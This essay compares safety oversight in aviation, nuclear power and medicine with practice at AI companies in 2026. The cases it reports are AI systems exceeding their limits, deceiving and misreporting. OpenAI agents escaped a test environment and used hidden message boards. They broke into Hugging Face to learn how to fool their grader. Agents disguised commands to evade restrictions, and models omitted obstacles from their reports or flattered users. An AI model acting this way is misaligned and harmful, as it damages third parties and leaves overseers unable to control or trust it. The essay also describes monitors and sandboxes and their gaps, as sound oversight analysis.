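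A model can act as soon as its developer connects it to tools. During training it may run programs and browse websites. Once staff start using it to write code, it may also have access to the systems that hold the company's secrets, including those for training and monitoring models. A rule that applied only on launch day would have come too late to prevent a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

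Approvals in aviation, nuclear power and medicine mostly control what reaches the public, because an aircraft that is still being designed can't hurt anyone. Regulators also control the first dangerous steps before that point.

| First dangerous step | Who must allow it | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a prototype | The FAA, with an experimental certificate | Essential crew only, away from crowded areas |
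| Loading fuel into a new reactor | The NRC, after the required inspections and tests | Power rises in stages |
| Giving a new drug to people | A review board, and the FDA if it doesn't object within 30 days | Low doses and few volunteers |
| Giving a new AI model tools inside the company | The company | Whatever the company decides |

These limits don't make the early steps safe. A Gulfstream business jet crashed on a test flight in New Mexico in 2011, killing all four people on board. In 2006, six healthy men in a London hospital received the first human doses of the drug TGN1412 within about 90 minutes, and all six suffered organ failure but survived. European regulators later advised researchers to wait between dosing the first volunteers, so that they could stop if one reacted badly.

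OpenAI has adopted something similar for its own staff. According to Astra's system card, the model had to pass a set of behaviour tests before the company used it internally. OpenAI then used it on a small scale before making it widely available to employees as a coding agent. The company also encrypted the saved copies of the model, and its monitors could page a person to stop a task. It paused internal work that didn't meet these rules. Most of the rules were introduced after the Hugging Face attack, much as the London trial led to new advice on first doses. But in this case, the company wrote the rules itself and judged whether it had followed them.

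California has begun to introduce outside oversight of this stage. Its law requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. At the pace of releases in autumn 2026, a company could train a model, use it internally and release it between two summaries.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, would go further. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration and doubts that one for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor. Still, the proposal puts the decision at the right point, before the model starts learning to act. It would work much better if someone outside the company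 had to accept the document.

### When companies held back

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI said it would not release the model at all, although some early reports called the decision a delay.

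OpenAI probably lost something by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement, especially on long tasks without human help. Deception would do the most damage on those same tasks. OpenAI found a fault in internal tests and management gave up a launch because of it, which is how a release decision should work. The loss was limited, though, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only that month.

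Outsiders find it harder to tell what standard a model must meet. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. The FDA may take longer than that just to check whether a new drug's application is complete. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card, GPT-6.2 behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A model can evidently meet the standard while being slightly more dishonest in one way than its predecessor. That might be a reasonable trade for other improvements, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing the standard.

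OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August and said that the company had moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack in July it stopped some frontier training for two weeks to improve its isolation of training systems, its network controls and its monitoring. It then resumed smaller work but held back some larger runs until it had set stricter requirements. On 28 August it restarted a large run that it had paused earlier. The stops were therefore partial and varied in length, and some training continued through much of the period.

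The second pause began about four weeks after that restart. In September a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so the improved network controls had evidently left a gap. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access for the models (Reuters, 2026).

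Anthropic has held back in a different way, by limiting who can use a model. In April 2026 it gave Mythos, its model with strong hacking skills, to only about 50 organisations. In June it expanded access to about 200, according to the legal news site Mondaq. This resembles the phases of a drug trial, except that a drug company needs the regulator's agreement before moving to wider use. On 30 November Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models.

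In all these cases, the company itself decided when the problem was solved. After the FAA grounded the 787, by contrast, Boeing had to redesign the battery and its housing and get the FAA to approve the changes before the aircraft could return to service.

### Changing something already approved

Change control is a rule that no alteration to an approved system takes effect until someone has assessed its effect on safety and recorded the result. Without it, an approval would mean little, because the company could alter the product the next day. Regulators cannot review every change, so the older industries require permission only for large ones, and the main difficulty is deciding which changes count as large.

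American reactor operators follow 10 CFR 50.59 when deciding whether they can make a change without the NRC's approval. The operator first checks whether the change affects anything in the safety analysis that it keeps up to date for the NRC. If so, it works through eight questions, including whether the change would make an accident more than minimally more likely or its consequences more than minimally worse, and whether it could cause a kind of accident that the analysis doesn't cover. If any answer is yes, or if the change affects the licence's technical limits, the operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC before going ahead. Otherwise it can make the change, but it must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary within two years.

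This system depends on the operator answering honestly and well. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators with redesigned ones and concluded that most of the changes did not need the NRC's advance approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes, and neither of the plant's two working reactors ran again.

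Suppose that four organisations each want to make a modest change in the same week.

If an aircraft maker wants the low-fuel warning to sound five minutes earlier, its engineers trace every part of the software that uses the same value, rerun the tests on those parts and check that the new warning can't drown out a more urgent one. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on how the aircraft operates or on its other safety characteristics. This one alters what pilots hear and when, so it could well count as major, and the FAA would then have to approve it. Another company that wanted to sell the same upgrade would need a supplemental type certificate, which is the approval for a major change to someone else's design. The process could take months for either company, even if the change is only a few lines of code.

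A reactor operator wants staff to open a cooling valve by hand after an accident, because the automatic opener often needs repair. The change would alter only a page of the procedure, and the operator could correct a spelling mistake on that page the same afternoon. But people under stress may open the valve late or forget it, so this change could make the valve more than minimally likely to fail when the plant needs it. If so, the operator must apply for a licence amendment, which often takes about a year.

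A drug company wants to mix its blood-pressure tablets in larger batches. If the new batches are no more than ten times the size of those it used to support its application, and the equipment works the same way, the company can usually make the change and tell the FDA in its next annual report. It still tests whether the tablets dissolve as before. If it switched to a different way of making the tablets, it would probably have to submit a supplement to its application and wait for approval.

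An AI company wants its deployed model to ask users for confirmation less often, because customers find the questions annoying. This change removes a person from a safety step, roughly the reverse of the reactor valve example. The company would probably retrain the model slightly, rerun its tests and try the new version on a small share of users. If the results looked good, it could send the update to everyone within days, without asking a regulator.

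OpenAI did something comparable in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans. The company's tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The ability to reverse a change quickly is an advantage over medicine, where a drug company can't recall a tablet that a patient has swallowed, and it is a fair reason for lighter rules. But three days was long enough for many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users to take bad advice. OpenAI later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

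AI companies record some of their changes in public. In December 2025, OpenAI used *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) to add GPT-5.2 to an older card, explaining that its approach to safety was largely the same. California requires large developers to publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" model, but lets them explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial.

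The Astra card has a dated list of changes, much like the revision record in an aircraft manual. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was the one it had released 26 days earlier, but people could now leave it working around the clock. A reactor operator that changed how it used its equipment this much would have to ask whether the change made possible a kind of accident that the original analysis did not cover. OpenAI may well have asked the same question, but it did not need a regulator to agree with its answer.

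## Safety as part of everyday work

Regulators approve an aircraft or a reactor on the assumption that people will run and maintain it properly. That takes thousands of small jobs, which people have to do even when they are tired or bored and nothing seems wrong. The older industries have made many of these jobs routine. For example, pilots check the wing flaps before every take-off, whether or not they suspect a problem.

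### A morning at an airline

Before a passenger flight with two pilots, each must state that they are fit to fly. American rules limit them to eight or nine hours of flying a day, depending on when they start, and to 60 hours on duty in any seven days. They must also have ten hours off beforehand, including the chance to sleep for eight. The airline can extend a duty day slightly if something unforeseen happens, but beyond that it must find another crew. The FAA left cargo airlines under older, looser rules because of the cost, although cargo pilots often fly at night.

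Pilots set the controls, and then one reads a checklist aloud while the other looks at each control and answers. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit skipped the checklist that covered the flaps. The aircraft took off with its flaps retracted and crashed, killing 156 people. An automatic warning should have alerted the pilots, but it had no electrical power.

Airlines also train crews to speak up. In 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing gear problem. His crew knew fuel was low and mentioned it, but they didn't press the point. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. In 1981 United began training its crews to work as a team, and the FAA now requires such training. First officers practise in a simulator how to state a concern, propose a solution and, if the captain doesn't respond, take control.

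At the National Academies workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard listed reasons people keep quiet about safety, including steep hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. The training helps with all of these by making it part of the first officer's job to question the captain. Accidents are now so rare that it is hard to tell how many the training has prevented.

### A shift at a reactor

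A reactor operator's licence covers a particular plant. To get one, a trainee has to pass a written exam and a practical test approved by the NRC. The licence lasts six years, but to keep using it the operator must work at least five 12-hour shifts or seven 8-hour shifts every three months. Retraining is continuous and includes a practical test every year. Federal rules also limit working time, normally to 16 hours in any 24 and 72 hours in any seven days.

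At the start of a shift at a nuclear plant, the new crew reads the log, walks along the control panels with the outgoing crew and asks about anything unusual. The plant's licence sets time limits for abnormal readings as well as for broken equipment. At the Davis-Besse plant, for example, if the air around the reactor rose above 120°F (49°C), the crew had eight hours to correct the temperature and, if that failed, six more to take the reactor down to standby, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002).

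Smaller problems go into the corrective action programme, the plant's system for recording faults and making sure someone fixes them. A worker who notices a dripping valve or a wrong label writes a condition report. Managers rank the new reports, usually every working day, and give each one an owner and a deadline. If the problem is serious, federal rules require the operator to find its cause and prevent a repeat. A plant's staff can write thousands of these reports a year. Most are trivial, but together they can show that a fault keeps recurring, such as a valve that has dripped five times.

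### A day in hospital

The World Health Organization introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. Surgical teams using it pause before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, ask about allergies and likely blood loss, and introduce themselves.

A nurse may scan a patient's wristband and the drug's barcode before giving a dose. Many hospitals have a second nurse independently check doses of dangerous drugs such as insulin. Doctors also hold regular meetings to review deaths and complications, where a junior surgeon might have to explain why he didn't call for help sooner.

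Hospitals still harm many patients. The one-in-four figure that David Bates gave the National Academies workshop came from his own research. Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, checked the records of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found harm from medical care in 23.6% of them, most often from drugs. But much of this harm, such as an unpredictable reaction to the right medicine, would have happened even with good care. Reviewers judged that 6.8% of admissions involved preventable harm, and that in 1% the preventable harm was serious. Even 1% would be extraordinarily high for an airline, though hospital patients, unlike most airline passengers, are usually already ill.

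### Whether the surgical checklist saves lives

The best-known evidence for the checklist comes from Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*. They followed 3,733 patients in eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. Hospitals in many countries soon adopted the checklist.

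Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist under a provincial mandate, which gave researchers a much larger test. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with a similar number in the three months after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. The results are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more. They don't rule out a useful benefit, but they make it hard to believe that the checklist halves deaths wherever hospitals introduce it. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a later review of 25 studies, also found mixed results.

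Researchers debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). David Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed out that surgical deaths were already falling, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the checklist's effect. The one published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no clear fall in deaths. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande replied that three months was too short, and that the Ontario figures included many minor operations that patients rarely die from. They cited Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39% during a programme that helped hospitals use the checklist. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme. But hospitals that complete a voluntary programme are probably already better run, and Haynes and Gawande largely accepted this.

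Part of the disagreement may come from treating a completed form as a completed check. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, which the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape thought unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Later studies support his doubts. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared medical records with video of 45 operations in a Copenhagen hospital. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so they would have missed silent checks. But the staff knew they were being filmed, so their usual compliance may have been lower.

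Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) studied how such a gap can arise in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*. They watched 51 operations at a large Ontario teaching hospital and saw nurses tick every box before the surgeon had made the first cut. Nurses told them that the team never held the final discussion, yet the box for it was always ticked. The hospital wanted every chart complete, and a nurse who left a box blank could have it reported back as an error three weeks later. Many nurses believed that the electronic form would accept only "yes". Nurses also had no power to make a surgeon stop and talk. The study shows how managers can make a safety record less accurate by insisting that it be complete. It covered one hospital, several years after the mandate, so it can't explain the Ontario results by itself.

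### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had licensed operators, condition reports and a programme for controlling corrosion. Yet for several years its staff cleaned up the signs of a dangerous leak without finding the leak.

The water that cools this type of reactor contains boric acid. When the water leaks, it evaporates and leaves a white crust, which can corrode ordinary steel if it gets wet. In November 1998 staff found the crust on the plant's air coolers and washed it off. By May 2001 they had done this 28 times. The engineer in charge started the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as the last one was over, and other teams began to schedule jobs around the cleaning trips.

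Boric acid and rust also clogged the filters of the radiation monitors meant to detect leaks. The plant moved the monitors' air sampling points, brought in extra air filters and got the NRC to relax the rule requiring a shutdown when the monitors were out of action. The NRC's task force found three condition reports about the monitors, none of which raised the possibility that they were detecting a leak. The plant's total unexplained leakage stayed below the licence limit of one gallon a minute, so that limit never forced a shutdown. The licence also forbade any leak through the reactor vessel itself, but staff had not established that there was one.

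During the refuelling in April 2000, an engineer began a corrosion checklist. He noted heavy leakage and red-brown deposits, a sign of rusting steel, and recommended a detailed inspection. Nobody finished the checklist, and some engineers told the task force that they saw little value in it. On the inspection video, staff sounded astonished by "mountains" of boric acid on top of the reactor vessel. They washed off what they could, left the rest near the centre and restarted the plant. Managers had classed this cleaning as decontamination, so it got less attention than safety work would have.

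Workers found the hole in March 2002 only because a metal nozzle tipped over while they were repairing it. The steel that should have held the nozzle upright was gone, and the remaining steel lining was about three-eighths of an inch thick.

Production pressure was part of the cause. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), a leaked confidential report by the nuclear industry's own safety body blamed the plant for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same. The staff also wrongly believed that dry boric acid on a hot reactor vessel would do little damage, and nobody was eager to test that assumption because it allowed the plant to restart on time. In 2006 the plant's operating company agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor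 Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). A jury later convicted two men of concealing facts and making false statements.

Normalisation of deviance is when people gradually come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, and NASA's engineers accepted a little more damage each time the shuttle came back safely. Workers at Davis-Besse first cleaned the air coolers in response to something odd, but by the twentieth cleaning they treated it as a chore. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, expects the same drift in AI systems, as safeguards weaken under financial or political pressure.

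### The working day at an AI company

AI companies' strongest daily routines come from running websites. Engineers take turns being on call, release changes to a small share of users first and write a review after an outage. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes a rule much like a reactor's operating limit. A service has an allowance for failures, such as 0.1% of requests over three months. If it uses up the allowance, the team stops launching new features until the service is reliable again. No public evidence shows that any frontier AI company automatically stops launches when its models deceive users or ignore instructions too often. The companies could easily adopt such a rule, because they already count this behaviour in their tests.

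Monitoring of models at work is newer. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its staff's use of coding agents, and that the rest came mostly from unusual or local setups. Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) that another AI model read each session after it ended, including the agent's private reasoning, and passed suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the serious cases reached a person within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents disguising commands to get past restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated process kept asking an agent for the time, and after hundreds of requests the agent began replying with instructions to delete security keys.

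This was a routine with wide coverage and a time limit. But a monitor that reads finished sessions works more like a hospital's case review than a second pilot, because the agent has already acted. By September, OpenAI's monitors could page someone to stop a task. OpenAI also said the monitor had caught every problem its employees had reported independently. That is encouraging, but this comparison can't reveal problems that both the monitor and the employees missed.

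Companies limit what agents may do in two main ways. They can require an agent to get a person's approval before each risky step, or they can run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files and websites it can reach. When Anthropic added a sandbox to its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, it warned that people who keep clicking "approve" may stop reading what they approve. In the company's own use, the sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. Bates similarly predicted at the National Academies workshop that people would watch AI less closely as it became more accurate. A sandbox doesn't depend on a person staying attentive, so it is the better protection for anything it can cover. Someone still has to check it for gaps, such as the configuration error that gave an OpenAI research model internet access.

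AI companies also have launch checklists, in the form of tests that a model must pass before staff or customers can use it. But the expert testers who had vague doubts about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had no formal way to stop its launch. An airline's first officer with similar doubts could at least have refused to take off until someone looked into them. Checklists suit a launch to hundreds of millions of people, which is hardly exploratory, though researchers may object to using them for exploratory work.

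Nuclear plants are also ahead of AI companies in testing safeguards that staff seldom see in action. They start their backup generators about once a month to make sure they work. Anthropic's classifiers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A company could send its classifiers a few forbidden questions every day by each route that customers use, and alert the on-call engineer if one got through.

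The law does not require engineers to hold a personal licence to start a large training run or give an agent access to company systems. Companies do train their staff. Microsoft, for example, reported that 99% of its employees had completed a 2023 course on business conduct that included a section on responsible AI. That rate measures only whether employees finished the course, whereas reactor operators must show an examiner every year that they can handle an emergency.

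Working hours differ even more. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity. That is the legal maximum for an airline pilot. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that his team built and launched the coding agent Codex in seven weeks, and that he worked most weekends and until 11 or midnight most nights. He also said OpenAI took safety more seriously than outsiders might guess, especially practical dangers such as abuse and self-harm. Long hours may do little harm when a researcher can recheck her results the next day, but they matter more when an engineer has to decide at 3 a.m. whether to cut off a model that may be misbehaving.

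### What a visitor could look for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors should see internal records and interview staff, but warns that audits could themselves become a box-ticking exercise. An auditor with that access could learn a lot from a few ordinary requests.

She could start by choosing a recent launch herself and comparing the signed checklist with the computer logs. If someone ticked "testing complete" on Monday but the tests ended on Wednesday, the company has the same problem as the Ontario hospital. She could then ask to see a checklist on which somebody answered "no", and ask what happened next. If a company launches every few weeks and can't produce one, either its launches have gone unusually well or its staff have learned not to answer "no".

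The alarm that goes off most often is also worth asking about. If the routine is working, someone can explain the cause and say when the repair is due. It is a bad sign if the team has become very efficient at clearing the alarm, as the staff at Davis-Besse did at cleaning their air coolers. Temporary exceptions, such as a team running its agents outside the monitoring system, are worth asking about too. Every company has some, so their age matters more than their number. An exception that has lasted a year with no owner and no end date has become normal practice.

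The visitor may learn more from talking to junior staff than from a presentation by the head of safety. She could ask an on-call engineer what would make him shut a model down, whether he needs permission and when he last practised doing it. If he has to look up the answers, the procedure is probably written down but rarely practised. She could also ask what staff get bonuses for. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned the National Academies workshop that rewarding staff for an accident-free record can teach them not to report accidents. The EU's code of practice suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and a company that runs them could show her the results for each team.

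Finally, she could ask the company to slip a fake case of serious misbehaviour into its monitoring system and time how long a person takes to act on it. Ideally, the company would do this on a Sunday night without telling whoever is on call.

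## Reporting failures and learning from them

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. To learn from one, people have to report it, work out why it happened and change a procedure or a machine. They also have to tell others who could make the same mistake, a step organisations easily forget.

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning TWA's.

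### Aviation

The FAA started a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA began collecting the reports instead, because it had no power to punish anyone. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

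A captain who mishears a controller and climbs to the wrong altitude, for example, can write to NASA about what happened and why. Analysts with flying or air traffic experience read her report and may phone her for details. They then remove her name and send back the slip it was on, stamped with the date. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes anonymous reports in a database and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter. It can't order changes, so the FAA and the airlines decide whether to make them.

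The stamped slip gives the captain limited immunity. The FAA may still record that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she sent the report within 10 days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no other violation in the past five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who prove unfit to fly.

Just culture is a policy under which an organisation doesn't punish people for honest mistakes that they report, but does punish recklessness. The difficult cases fall between the two. For example, a mechanic might skip a step that everyone on his shift skips because the right tool is always missing. A useful test, popularised by the psychologist James Reason, is to ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the mechanic won't help, because the next one will skip the step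 too.

NASA warns that the reports it collects can't show how often something happens. If reports of mishearing double, pilots may be mishearing instructions more often, or they may just be more willing to admit it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, so it can criticise the FAA, whose own rules or inspections may have contributed to a crash. An airline must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The airline and the manufacturer help collect the facts but don't write the conclusions. A final report usually takes one to two years. The NTSB looks for causes and leaves legal blame to the courts, and people suing for damages can't use its report as evidence.

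The NTSB can only recommend changes. The government must answer a recommendation to the FAA within 90 days, but it can refuse, as the FAA did when asked to require separate seats for small children.

### Nuclear power

Reactor operators have much less time to report. Under 10 CFR 50.72, an operator must phone the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours to report some other events and eight hours for others, such as discovering a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working. Under 10 CFR 50.73, it must also send a written report within 60 days, giving the causes, any earlier similar events at the plant and the steps it will take to prevent another. The NRC publishes these reports.

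Reporting an incident to the regulator doesn't guarantee that other plants will learn from it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much more serious at another plant. The company still hadn't passed on his advice 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident, when a similar sequence of events led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island.

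The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects reports from every American plant, sends the lessons to the others and visits plants to check that they have acted on them. INPO keeps most of its findings confidential, which encourages plants to be frank but prevents outsiders from judging the result. The public learned what INPO thought of Davis-Besse in 2002 only because someone leaked its report.

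American nuclear power has no equivalent of the NTSB. The NRC investigates serious events itself, even when its own decisions may have contributed to them. The inspector general who criticised it over Davis-Besse worked inside the same agency.

Federal law protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns with their managers or the NRC. A worker whose employer punishes her for this can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days and may win back her job and lost pay. The NRC can also fine the employer, and its rules forbid employment agreements that discourage staff from talking to it. These protections don't always prevent retaliation. In 1996, after staff at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained that managers had punished people for raising concerns, the NRC ordered the owner to have outsiders oversee how it handled such concerns before the reactors could restart.

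### Medicine

American hospitals use the term "sentinel event" when care causes a patient's death or severe harm, or when something happens that never should, such as surgery on the wrong knee. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, expects a hospital to find the causes and write a plan for preventing another within 45 working days. An analysis that blamed only the surgeon's carelessness would be weaker than one that also explained why nobody could see the mark on the correct knee once the surgical drapes were in place.

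Hospitals don't generally have to tell the Joint Commission about a sentinel event, although many states require them to report some kinds of event. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the other cases, staff probably didn't think of the event as something to report. The hospitals rarely changed their practices after the events they did learn about.

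Drug side effects are also underreported. A company that learns of a serious side effect missing from its drug's label must tell the FDA within 15 days, but American doctors generally don't have to report side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that reporting systems typically missed about 94% of side effects. Even so, a dozen reports of an unusual kind of liver damage can be enough to start an inquiry, though they can't show how common the damage is.

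England has gone furthest towards the aviation model. Its Health Services Safety Investigations Body has had a legal mandate to investigate patient safety since 2023. It works separately from the regulators and generally keeps what staff tell it confidential.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. The agents obtained some internal data, but the harm was limited. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour in a hospital's systems or a power grid could have done much more harm.

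An accident investigator would first establish who knew what, and when. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's internal investigation, and Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees warned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests | Top executives |
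| Late May | Agents used an unauthorised message board and reached the internet without permission | One internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they let the tests continue | On-call staff |
| 5 July | The security team began repairing an internal service that agents had overloaded, which also wiped the message board; tests then resumed | The security team, though its leaders didn't know about the board |
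| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and trace the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepted responsibility | The public |

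Hugging Face discovered the attack and reported it to the police without knowing where it came from. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI took another three days to find out that it was responsible.

### Why nobody stopped the tests

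OpenAI had monitors for the coding agents its staff used, but they didn't cover the tests that led to the attack. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company ran tests on a separate system, which it didn't monitor by default. OpenAI had also removed some safeguards to see what the models could do. Removing safeguards is a reasonable way to measure a model's abilities, but OpenAI could still have monitored the agents during the tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack.

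The leaders of the July repair also didn't know the message board existed, though one team had seen it in late May and on-call staff had traced an alert to it on 27 June. The leaders fixed some real security problems, but they treated the overloaded service as the fault when it was partly a symptom. Davis-Besse's staff did much the same when they cleaned their air coolers without finding the leak. If the first team, the on-call staff and the repair team had recorded what they saw in one log, as reactor staff do with condition reports, someone might have connected their observations.

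Reason's test suggests caution in blaming the on-call staff who let the tests continue on 27 June. They may not have known what the other team had seen in May, and OpenAI has since had to clarify who can stop a test, so other engineers in their position might well have made the same choice. Punishing the staff would give the next on-call engineer a reason to say less about an alert.

The two employees' emails warned about monitoring during tests, and the lack of monitoring turned out to be one of the main reasons the agents got so far. The *New York Times*, in a story carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reported that executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

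The newspaper saw the messages, which is good evidence that the employees gave the warning and that executives answered it. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees' word. Large companies also receive many warnings, most of which don't precede a disaster. An investigator would want to read the other warnings from that year and check whether executives acted on any of them.

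OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, reports that he also said the company needed to improve faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

A Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), cites five people who said that employees had raised other security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. The employees worried mainly about spies and thieves, partly because anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about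 security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. It also says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems.

OpenAI may also have grown used to escapes. The employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while" and that staff always tried to fix the gaps. This looks like the normalisation of deviance, although one anonymous remark isn't enough to establish how common the attitude was.

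### What OpenAI published and changed

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the security company CrowdStrike helped check the findings. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page study the same day as the report.

The outside study shows that independent investigators can correct news reports of an incident. The investigators read about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought, and spoke to OpenAI staff. They found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool the program that marked their answers to a test. Many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce them.

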